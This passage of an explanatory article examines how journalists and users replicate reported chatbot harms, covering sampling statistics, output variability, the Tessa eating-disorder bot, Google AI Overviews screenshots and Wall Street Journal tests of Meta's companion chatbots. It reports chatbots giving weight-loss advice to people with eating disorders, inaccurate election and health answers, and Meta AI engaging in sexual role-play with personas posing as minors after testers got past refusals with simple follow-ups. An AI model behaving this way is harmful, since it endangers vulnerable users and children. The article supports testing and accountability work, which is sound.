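# Public replication of reported chatbot harms as informal accountability

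## What replication is and why one try proves little

Public replication of a reported chatbot harm means asking a chatbot a question again after someone has reported that it gave a dangerous answer. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to write replies. Some of those replies could hurt the reader, for instance by encouraging self-harm or giving a false voting deadline. The first public sign of trouble is often a single screenshot. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users then try the question themselves to see whether the report is true, and many try again once the company announces a fix. People outside the company have few other ways to check the report or the fix.

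In a hypothetical case, Ana asks a chatbot on her phone whether she can pour two cleaning products into the same bucket. It says yes, although the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and she posts a screenshot. The next day Ben, a journalist, types her prompt (the text a user enters) into the app on his own phone. This is a *replication*, in which someone other than the person who first reported the failure tries to reproduce it. A week later the company announces a fix, and Ben tries the prompt again. His second attempt is a *re-test*, a replication made after the company says it has fixed the failure or releases a new version.

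Ben now gets a clear warning. He then asks again with brand names instead of generic ones, then from a new account, then on the website instead of the phone. This is a *variation test*, a re-test that changes the wording, account or product surface (any channel for reaching the model, such as an app or website) to see whether the fix covers more than the reported prompt. If the dangerous answer comes back, the company may have fixed little beyond Ana's exact wording.

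Ben would most like to have the *harmful-response rate*, the share of test prompts or runs whose answer the testers judged harmful under a stated rule. The rate depends a good deal on that rule. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), a panel of more than 40 election officials and other experts rated 130 answers that five models had given to voters' questions. The rate was 40% when the newsroom counted an answer as harmful only if most of its raters thought so, and 49% for the same answers when one rater was enough. Each model answered each question only once, so these rates cover a range of questions but don't show how often a model would give a harmful answer to any one of them.

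### Testing without the power to compel

Ben's work is an informal kind of accountability because he has no legal powers. He cannot demand the company's logs, a count of the other users who got Ana's answer, or even a reply to his email. He can test the chatbot and publish what he finds, but any consequences depend on who reads it and how they respond. Customers may leave, the company may worry about its reputation, and a regulator may take an interest and use powers that Ben lacks.

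Proof News got about as much response as a tester can expect. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic replied to its findings, and Mistral did not. No company told the newsroom when its model's training data ended, an obvious question given how many outdated polling places appeared in the answers. Anthropic pointed to a new pop-up that would send people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter site. The company announced the pop-up after the test, but nothing in the published exchange indicates that the test prompted it.

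The testers wrote in Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024) that without data on the scale of the problem, "we are unable to hold AI platform companies accountable". That is a little too bleak, since four firms made on-the-record claims that other people could check. But the scale remained unknown because the companies do not publish what kinds of questions they receive.

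### What ordinary users find

Public replication is older than today's chatbots. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named it in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and defined it as the ways everyday users detect, understand and probe harmful machine behaviour while using a system. Their best-known case is Twitter's tool for cropping pictures. A researcher named Madland posted an image of himself and a Black colleague, and when Twitter's preview showed only Madland, he posted that too. Other users then posted their own pictures, including evidence both for and against the suspected pattern. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it.

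Shen and colleagues divide such an audit into four phases: someone starts it, others spread the word, users form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company then fixes the problem. Replication belongs to the third phase. The scheme ends with the fix, and users find out whether it worked by testing again.

Amateurs can find harms that a professional team missed because, according to the paper, some failures appear, or look like failures, only in a particular setting. One product team spent months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, then learned from users that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Experts cannot foresee every use, and they may lack the background to recognise a harm. Hired crowdworkers do not solve this problem, because someone else chooses their tasks. The argument applies fairly well to chatbots, where people hold long, personal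 conversations that no test set is likely to contain. However, it rests on a handful of case studies, and audits are less likely to become famous when the users who suspected a bias turn out to be wrong.

Twitter's users also had an advantage over Ben. Anyone who uploaded the same picture could expect much the same crop.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

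exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a chatbot has only two tokens to choose from. One opens a warning and has a score of 2, and the other opens a harmful answer and has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the harmful opening has a 12% chance of being chosen. That chance falls to 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 27% at a temperature of 2. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single draw can change the rest of the reply.

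A chatbot's answer can change even at a temperature of zero, where the software should pick the most likely token every time. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. This changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly, so the software may pick a different token when two are nearly tied. A stranger's request can therefore alter Ben's answer. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 completions were identical.

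Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't solve the tester's problem either, because it can change the result being measured. *GYROval* cites a worked example by Miller in which moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The tester gets steadier output, but at a setting that people using the app may never encounter.

Answers can also differ because of what surrounds the model. Companies place hidden instructions ahead of the user's text, and these can differ between the phone app and the website. A teenager's account may carry extra protections. Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier chats, so Ana's past conversations may have been part of the input that produced her answer, while Ben's new account had none to draw on. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang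 and colleagues reporting that, because of personalisation, identical prompts can draw different responses from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Separate safety filters may block a reply or attach a helpline number, and they may react to one wording but miss another.

Any one of these is hard to isolate from outside. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tried to measure the effect of account history by putting voters' questions to Google's AI search summaries from both a signed-out private window and an account with a record of election-sceptic browsing. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, Google began answering election questions with a bare list of links. All 79 answers from the sceptic account came on or after that date and were link lists, so the researchers could not separate the account's effect from Google's change. Some signed-out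 answers went back to prose on 10 to 12 February and again on 19 February. Two careful testers working a week apart could have given quite different but accurate descriptions of the product.

Google's change was visible, but providers can also put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. OpenAI gives developers a "fingerprint" field to help them notice such changes. In the classic demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. They also measured how often the same version gave inconsistent answers when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%, and a claimed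 change smaller than that could be noise.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Anyone who fails to replicate a report after two months may be talking to a different model.

### The app and the developer interface

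Testers often use the developer interface, or API, instead of the app. Programmers use the API to send prompts to a model from their own software, so testers can run thousands of prompts cheaply and keep exact records. But most of the public doesn't use the API, and companies whose models do badly tend to point this out.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline or go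 to vote on the wrong day. The products differed widely. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Gardner's announcement does not state whether the answers came from the apps or from developer interfaces, and for Claude the difference could matter. Claude learns from a fixed body of text, and Anthropic says it can find recent information when web search is enabled, so a test without search would probably turn up outdated answers. Anthropic also told Proof News in 2024 that its election pop-up would not appear through the developer interface. A missing pop-up would explain few errors, though, because a link to TurboVote does not correct a wrong date in the answer. Running the same prompts through the app and the developer interface on the same day, and publishing both sets of counts, would show how much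 the choice of interface contributes.

A Meta spokesperson responded to the same 2024 test by telling Proof News that using developer interfaces made the analysis "meaningless". The spokesperson said that when Meta put the same prompts to its consumer assistant, most responses directed users to official election resources. Proof News had conceded that the app might behave differently, but it answered that voters also use these models in other companies' products, often without knowing it. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different products, but it would be an error to report a result from one as a result about the other.

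A chatbot's answers can differ between interfaces without being more dangerous in one than in another. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from the developer interface, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, and found the largest and most consistent differences in readability, formatting and how the replies engaged the user. These differences can still affect what a patient understands. Outsiders also have no scalable way to recreate the consumer settings, so the paper recommends that regulators require developers to provide one.

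### How many tries are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives the harmful answer to Ana's prompt 5% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that one try avoids the harmful answer is 0.95, so the chance that n tries all avoid it is 0.95ⁿ. For ten tries, that is about 60%. Ben can ask ten times and get ten sensible warnings even if the chatbot is exactly as dangerous as Ana said. Similarly, if the company says it has fixed the problem but has changed nothing, Ben would still get ten harmless answers in a re-test about 60% of the time.

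Ben needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, because the chance of missing it in all n tries, 0.95ⁿ, first falls to 0.05 or below at n = 59.

He can also work out how high the true rate might still be after n clean tries. The usual choice is the rate p at which n clean tries in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

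| Clean tries in a row | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Highest rate still plausible (exact) | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 60% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In their second round, in January and February 2026, States United found no factual error in 402 answers, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3/402, or about 0.7%. But some of those answers were lists of links with no prose, which make hardly any claims that could be wrong. Excluding the 79 answers from the sceptic account raises the bound to about 0.9%, and a substantial share of the later signed-out Google answers were also link lists. The 402 answers covered many different questions, and the bound applies to the whole mixture, so answers to a single question could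 be wrong far more often. States United caution that the result may not hold beyond the questions, states and weeks they tested.

The first report should be treated differently from the tries that follow it because it wasn't drawn at random. If a million people ask a question and the chatbot fails once in 100,000 tries, about ten people get a harmful answer, and one screenshot is enough to start a story. At that rate, Ben will almost certainly see no harmful answers in ten tries. He would be wrong to conclude that Ana lied, even though her screenshot doesn't show that his readers face a high risk. Whether ten harmful answers in a million are tolerable depends on what those answers could lead to.

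All of this assumes that Ben's tries are independent, but they can easily fail to be. If he repeats the question within one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the input to the later ones. Tries from one account are also not independent if the failure depends on the account. Suppose the chatbot gives the harmful answer every time to 5% of accounts, perhaps because the company is testing a new version on them, and never to the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but if Ben makes all 60 tries from one account, he has a 95% chance of never seeing the failure, and more tries from that account wouldn't help. Ten tries from each of six accounts would raise his chance of seeing it from 5% to about 26%, and one try from each of 60 accounts would raise it to 95%.

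## Checking whether a report is true: the Tessa helpline bot and Google's AI Overviews

Ben has to find out whether Ana's screenshot is real before he can ask how often a chatbot fails. He could check it against the company's records, but he doesn't have them, and an official who answers within hours may not have looked at them either. In May 2023, an official at a US charity wrongly called a report a lie. A year later, some news outlets repeated an answer that Google says its product never gave.

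### Tessa, 24 to 30 May 2023

On 24 May 2023, the public radio network NPR reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, was closing the telephone and online helpline it had run for more than 20 years. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, had told the helpline's volunteers in March that the organisation would turn to Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The helpline's staff had recently unionised, so the closure caused a good deal of anger, and sceptics tested Tessa in its last days.

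Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field, had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she first asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its reply included resources for healthy eating. When she asked for more detail, Tessa gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram on 29 May.

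Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications and marketing, commented "this is a flat out lie" under the post, as The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reported the next day. Chase asked for screenshots, and Maxwell sent them. Chase then apologised briefly and deleted the comments, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

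Other people had begun trying the bot themselves. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, talked to Tessa for about fifteen minutes and posted her own screenshots. Jamie Drago, who works for an eating disorder treatment company, gave The Daily Dot a screenshot in which Tessa recommended cutting calories. On Tuesday 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell supplied the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

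NEDA's account of the failure shifted over the following days. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023), Thompson said that the language went against NEDA's policies, and that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without NEDA seeing anything like it. Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* reported that Thompson also told CNN that "bad actors" had been trying to trick the tool and that only a small percentage of users had received the harmful advice. By June, NEDA was blaming a change that its vendor had made.

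### What had changed inside the bot

Chase had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". That had been true of the original version. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University who helped lead the team that built Tessa, described it to NPR as a rule-based chatbot, meaning it chose from a limited set of replies people had written in advance. Her team had avoided generated text because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users.

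An official can check a complaint about a bot of that kind by searching its stock of replies for the reported sentence. If the sentence isn't there, the bot could not have produced it. Such a search could have supported Chase's denial, but Tessa no longer worked that way. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, the company that operated Tessa, told NPR that a systems upgrade in 2022 had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new replies. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. If Thompson is right, Chase was defending a version of Tessa that NEDA had stopped running some months before.

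The published evidence on Tessa's safety had gone out of date in the same way. Gizmodo found a 2022 paper whose authors had reviewed more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users, looking for inappropriate responses. The main weakness they noted was that Tessa responded poorly to messages its designers hadn't expected. A generative feature was an obvious remedy, but it meant that nobody could read everything the bot might say.

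Before Maxwell complained, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders association, reported in October 2022 that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording soon disappeared from the bot. Rauws said that it had come from the pre-written script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a second episode, in early 2023, that involved the generative feature, and said that NEDA itself had reported it to Cass. Thompson did not know which episode Rauws meant. If Rauws's account is correct, Thompson's statement that NEDA had seen nothing of the kind before Maxwell's report is doubtful.

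### What the second tester added

Maxwell's screenshots were enough to make Chase delete the comments, but an outsider had little reason to trust them over NEDA's denial. Conason's conversation made them more credible, because she typed different words and Tessa gave her the same weekly target and much the same advice about losing weight in a "healthy and sustainable" way. Two people could in principle have forged matching images, but Conason was putting her professional reputation behind hers, and Drago's screenshot provided a third example.

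Conason also made clear what she had typed. She told Tessa that she had gained weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised against weight loss because she had an eating disorder. Advice to lose weight slowly would look harmless in most settings, but Tessa gave it to someone who had just explained why she shouldn't follow it.

Conason's prompts are also the best evidence against the "bad actors" explanation. She told The Daily Dot that they resembled what many of her clients say. One prompt asked outright how far to cut calories, which a critic could fairly call leading. But neither woman needed to trick the bot. Tessa had already encouraged weight loss in response to Conason's earlier disclosure, and Maxwell had started with a neutral question about support.

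The replication could not show how many of the 2,500 users had received similar advice. None of the three testers reported how many times they had tried, and people who got a sensible answer had less reason to post it. Gizmodo's reporters tested Tessa before it went offline and found only that it failed to respond to two short statements of distress about body and weight, which is not the failure Maxwell reported. If Gizmodo had been the only outlet to check, readers might have concluded that Maxwell was exaggerating. Thompson's "small percentage" may have been right, but as Maxwell pointed out, people outside NEDA could not check it.

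### The Google answers that never appeared

Google launched AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, in the United States on 14 May 2024. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of absurd summaries. Some of the screenshots were real, including one that advised adding glue to pizza sauce and another that recommended eating rocks. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports running the rock query and getting the same answer.

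Another screenshot appeared to show Google suggesting suicide to a user who had said they were depressed. On 28 May, The New Daily (2024) listed it among the advice users had received. Two days later Liz Reid, Google's head of search, responded in Google's post *AI Overviews*. Reid accepted that the glue and rock answers were genuine and explained where they came from. But she wrote that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots", including dangerous answers about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and that those AI Overviews "never appeared".

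Quartz stated as fact that AI Overviews had given the depression answer, then quoted Reid's denial a few lines later. The New York Times printed a correction after an apparently faked screenshot misled it, according to Proof News' *Lessons from Google's AI mistakes*, which does not identify the image. Users of the social network X can attach corrections called Community Notes to posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves one from early June that labels an image of the depression answer as digitally altered and cites the fact-checking site Snopes. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves another, on a different post, from 19 September, so the fake was still circulating almost four months after Google's denial.

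Platformer argued that the fake screenshots hardly mattered, because Google had made any screenshot believable by recommending that people eat rocks. That's a fair comment on Google's reputation but much too loose a standard for reporting harm. Hardly anyone will eat a rock because Google suggested it, but a system that recommends suicide to depressed people needs urgent action, and the public should know which one Google had built.

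Google's denial is probably true. Reid admitted to embarrassing errors in the same post, so the company was not simply denying everything, and the Community Notes writers could cite Snopes. But the post doesn't explain how Google established that an answer had never appeared among billions of daily queries. Reid instead encouraged anyone who came across the screenshots "to do a search themselves to check".

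### Why a failed search doesn't expose a fake

Reid's advice was reasonable in the first days but nearly useless by the time she gave it. In the same post, she announced more than a dozen technical changes, including new limits on when health queries would trigger a summary. The New York Times tried the six queries Google had used to demonstrate the feature at its launch, and by that Friday only one still produced an overview (*Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws*, 2024). A reader who searched for the depression answer in June and found no summary could not have told whether the screenshot was forged or Google had switched the summary off.

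Genuine answers disappeared in this way. For a few days, Google treated an alumni magazine's joke as fact and told users that the nineteenth-century president Andrew Johnson had earned 14 degrees from the University of Wisconsin, many of them in recent decades. By the time Proof News published its article, the reporter could no longer get that overview. The reporter also repeated a reader's search about the cost of commuting in San Francisco and got an answer with a completely different error.

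Some arithmetic shows how little a failed replication can prove. Let π be the probability, before any testing, that a screenshot is genuine. Let p be the chance that a single try reproduces the answer if it is. Assume that a forged answer never comes up. After n independent tries without success, the probability that the screenshot is genuine is

π(1 − p)ⁿ / [π(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − π)]

The table starts from even odds, π = 0.5, and supposes that ten tries have all failed.

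| How often a genuine answer would recur | Chance of ten failures if genuine | Probability that it is genuine after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tries | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% of tries | 11% | 10% |
| 5% of tries | 60% | 37% |
| 1% of tries | 90% | 47% |
| Never, because the company has since changed the product | 100% | 50% |

Ten failed attempts to reproduce an answer are strong evidence that the image is fake only if a real answer would have come up often and the product hasn't changed. In the last row, the tester has learned nothing. One clean reproduction is far more informative because it shows that the system can give the answer, even if the first image was faked.

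Testers often can't tell which row describes their case. The Next Web (2026) described a report by the news site Futurism that Google's AI Overviews were presenting monsters from SCP, a shared world of online horror fiction, as real. When another outlet, Digital Trends, repeated the searches, some of the answers correctly called the creatures fictional. Google may have quietly fixed part of the problem, or the answers may just have varied from one search to the next.

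### Better evidence than a screenshot

Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, which looks authentic because the rest of the page is real. A screen recording is harder to fake, particularly if it shows the user typing the prompt and the answer arriving. Reloading a saved chat during the recording also helps, because the browser fetches the text again from the company's server, which removes any local edits.

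Several chatbots let users create a shared link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own website. For a reporter this is much better than an image, because the user can't rewrite the bot's replies there. The page may still omit things that shaped the replies, such as custom instructions or memories from earlier chats. The user or the company can also take it down, so a careful reporter archives it. Search summaries are harder to preserve, because a link to a Google search runs the search again and may bring up a different summary. Anyone who sees a harmful one needs to record it immediately, with the query, date and whole page visible.

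The company's logs would settle most disputes, and companies are sometimes willing to check. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested Google's image search on stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the overviews made false claims or failed to recognise that the footage was not authentic. The British fact-checkers, who have received funding from Google, often couldn't get the same overview twice. But Google told them it had reproduced some of the errors, and blamed the visual search results that fed the summaries. This is about as good a confirmation as an outsider can get, because Google had the most reason to deny the problem.

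Companies can also have a legitimate reason to keep logs private. Rauws declined to describe the early 2023 episode with Tessa because the data belonged to a user whose permission Cass would have needed. But permission is easy to get when the user is the first reporter. Maxwell could have authorised Cass to confirm her transcript, and NEDA could have asked for it before anyone accused her of lying.

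Totals drawn from logs are harder to interpret than a single transcript. Reid wrote that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview, a figure outsiders could not recalculate. It counts distinct queries, so a bad answer to a popular question counts once, however many people saw it. It also covers only content that broke Google's policies, such as harmful or obscene material, so it leaves out wrong answers that broke no policy.

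### Liver tests, January 2026

By early 2026 the argument was no longer about whether the answers were real. The Guardian ran health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the findings, Pancreatic Cancer UK called one piece of dietary advice for patients "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help. The Guardian also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times.

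Google objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but did not claim that anyone had forged these answers. It said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The objection has some merit, since cropping can remove the sentence that tells a reader to see a doctor. Full-page captures would have shown whether the summaries included those links and recommendations.

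On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two queries about the normal ranges for liver blood tests and for liver function tests. The summaries had listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease might have mistaken an abnormal result for a healthy one. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that by Tuesday morning neither search produced an overview. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) reported that overviews remained for other examples the Guardian had flagged.

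Google would not comment on individual removals. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That doesn't really contradict the Guardian's experts, because a list of reference values can be correct for the laboratory that published it and still mislead a patient whose own range is different.

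Although Google had announced no fix, the Guardian then ran what amounts to a variation test, trying two shorter versions of the liver question that used the abbreviation "lft", for liver function test. Both still produced AI summaries. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) concluded that Google had blocked only the phrases the newspaper had flagged. But when TechCrunch tried the variations several hours after the Guardian's story appeared, none produced an overview, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

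Both results can be right. Most likely, Google read the story and extended the block to the wordings printed in it, though chance or a difference between accounts could also explain the change. If Google did extend the block, TechCrunch's check is weak evidence about rewordings that no newspaper had published, which are the ones that matter to most patients. The order of events in January 2026 looks a lot like Google fixing queries one by one, although Reid had written in 2024 that it doesn't simply do that. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but complained that Google could switch off a single result without dealing with the wider problem of AI Overviews on health.

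Switching off an overview doesn't necessarily remove the answer from the page. After Google stopped summarising the Wisconsin joke in 2024, it still presented the joke as fact in a "featured snippet", an older feature that quotes a web page in a box above the results. For the liver queries, Gizmodo found short excerpts from web pages where the overview had been. Google also still offered AI Mode, which Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes as a chatbot-like interface within the search engine, so a patient could get a generated answer with one more click. In several of TechCrunch's searches, the top result was the Guardian's own article about the removal, so the original report had already changed some of the results that people repeating the queries would see.

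## Meta's companion chatbots: whether staged tests count as evidence

A company can accept that its chatbot gave a harmful answer and still object that the tester provoked it. Meta responded this way in April 2025, after a newspaper tested its companion chatbots, which play characters such as a friend or partner. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta criticised the test but did not deny what the chatbots had done.

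The Wall Street Journal investigated Meta's chatbots for *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) after people familiar with the company's products told the newspaper that staff were worried about minors. From January, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and with characters that users had created in its AI Studio tool. The reporters played *test personas*, invented users of various ages. They registered some Instagram accounts to 13-year-olds, and in some conversations the supposed child began by giving an age and school grade.

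Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with these accounts, and sometimes escalated it. Many user-created characters would also do so with users who presented as minors, and some characters posed as minors themselves. Chatbots using celebrities' licensed voices behaved the same way, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this. Meta AI often refused or steered the conversation towards something innocent, but the testers could regularly get past that with a simple follow-up. The article does not say how many conversations included harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

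According to the newspaper's sources, some of this behaviour followed from Meta's decision to exempt romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The sources said Meta did this after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the product team was too cautious. Staff warned that the exemption would expose minors to sexual role-play. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

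### What changed, and what the later tests obtained

Meta changed its products after the Journal shared its findings. It created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some characters that had presented as minors began to call themselves "ageless", though not consistently.

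When the reporters tested again in the days before publication, Meta AI still often permitted sexual role-play when the user claimed to be under age. Adults had kept the feature, so the new limit probably depended on the birthday in the account and ignored what the user said in the conversation. If so, the fix would have done very little to protect a 14-year-old who had signed up with a false birthday. One sexualised character was also still available two months after the newspaper had given Meta transcripts of its conversations.

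Within days, another outlet checked a different part of the product. For 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, a reporter tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with under-18 birthdays and got an error page each time, while adult accounts still worked. Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The check confirmed the block existed but could not show when it began or whether the newspaper's report had caused it. Zuckerberg had reportedly approved barring teen accounts from user-created characters some time before the article appeared.

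### Meta's objection

A Meta spokesman told the Journal that the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products". Meta also said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18, according to *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (Gülen, 2025).

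The argument against the tests is that the testers worked hard to create situations that real users hardly ever create, and that sexual responses are rare in Meta's records. Both premises contain some truth, but they don't imply that the tests show nothing about real use.

### How contrived the tests were

The testers were not ordinary users. They were looking for a failure, they kept going after refusals, and some of their questions were odd ones for a teenager to ask. Persistence makes a tester much more likely to see a failure. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing on each turn (one message and its reply), and the turns are independent, a tester who stops after 10 turns has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while one who continues for 200 turns has about an 87% chance. Both could truthfully report that the chatbot "can" fail, but readers would want to know how many turns the tester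 had tried.

The Journal published neither the number of turns nor the number of attempts, so it left itself open to the claim about "hours". A better report would have stated how many conversations the testers started, how many failed, how many turns each failure took, how many refusals came first, and whether the user or the chatbot introduced the sexual theme. A few complete transcripts, with the explicit parts removed, would have let readers judge the scripts.

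Still, much of the evidence suggests that the failure was easy to produce. The newspaper quoted an internal note in which a Meta employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when told that the user was 13. The employee was describing Meta's own *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Some characters also started romantic scenarios without being steered. In one conversation, a reporter in Oakland, California, gave his age as 43 and let a character that described itself as a high school student direct the story. The character had already suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him, and it went on to produce a romantic scenario.

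Meta's written rules are also hard to reconcile with calling the tests "hypothetical". In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to a later KSL NewsRadio report. Common Dreams reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. The document did not authorise everything the newspaper's testers had obtained, but someone at Meta had evidently thought romantic conversations with children likely enough to write guidance about them.

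Meta has also used staged tests. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, hundreds of contractors posed as minors and sent prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to rival companies' chatbots. One round, in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. In eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, a Meta spokesperson defends the project as testing and benchmarking that helps make chatbots safe and suitable for young users. That sensible defence applies equally to a newspaper that tests a chatbot while posing as an invented 13-year-old. Meta could still object to a badly designed script, but it can't reasonably dismiss a test just because the child was invented.

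### What the 0.02% figure measures

Meta's 0.02% is a share of a total that the company did not give. If its chatbots sent 100 million responses to under-18s in those 30 days (an invented total), 20,000 of them would be sexual. If the 100 million responses went to one million teenagers and each affected teenager received one sexual response, 20,000 teenagers, or 2%, would be affected. If each affected teenager instead received 20 in a long role-play, 1,000 teenagers, or 0.1%, would be affected. Meta's percentage is the same in both cases, though the second group may have suffered much more.

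The figure also weakens the claim that the problem was hypothetical. Some real minors were receiving what the newspaper described, unless all the sexual content was harmless, such as answers about puberty, or went only to testers.

A low share of sexual responses cannot show that the chatbot is hard to provoke, either. Let *a* be the share of responses that follow a teenager's attempt to start sexual role-play, and *f* the fraction of those attempts in which the chatbot goes along. If the chatbot never raises the subject itself, the share of all responses that are sexual is *a* × *f*. Chatbots that go along at very different rates can therefore produce Meta's figure, as these invented values show.

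| Responses that follow an attempt (*a*) | How often the chatbot goes along (*f*) | Sexual share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.02% |

In the top row, the chatbot has no working safeguard, but hardly anyone has tried sexual role-play with it. In the bottom row, many teenagers try and the safeguard nearly always works. A staged test can tell these chatbots apart because it estimates *f*, at least for the scripts the testers use. It cannot estimate *a*, because the testers decide how often to try. A newspaper therefore can't conclude from hundreds of staged conversations that sexual role-play is common among teenagers on Instagram, nor can Meta conclude from 0.02% that a 13-year-old who tries it will be refused.

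A parent mostly wants to know *f*, because their own child may be one of the few who try. A regulator deciding how urgent the problem is also needs the number of children affected, which only the company can supply.

### Who can check the figure

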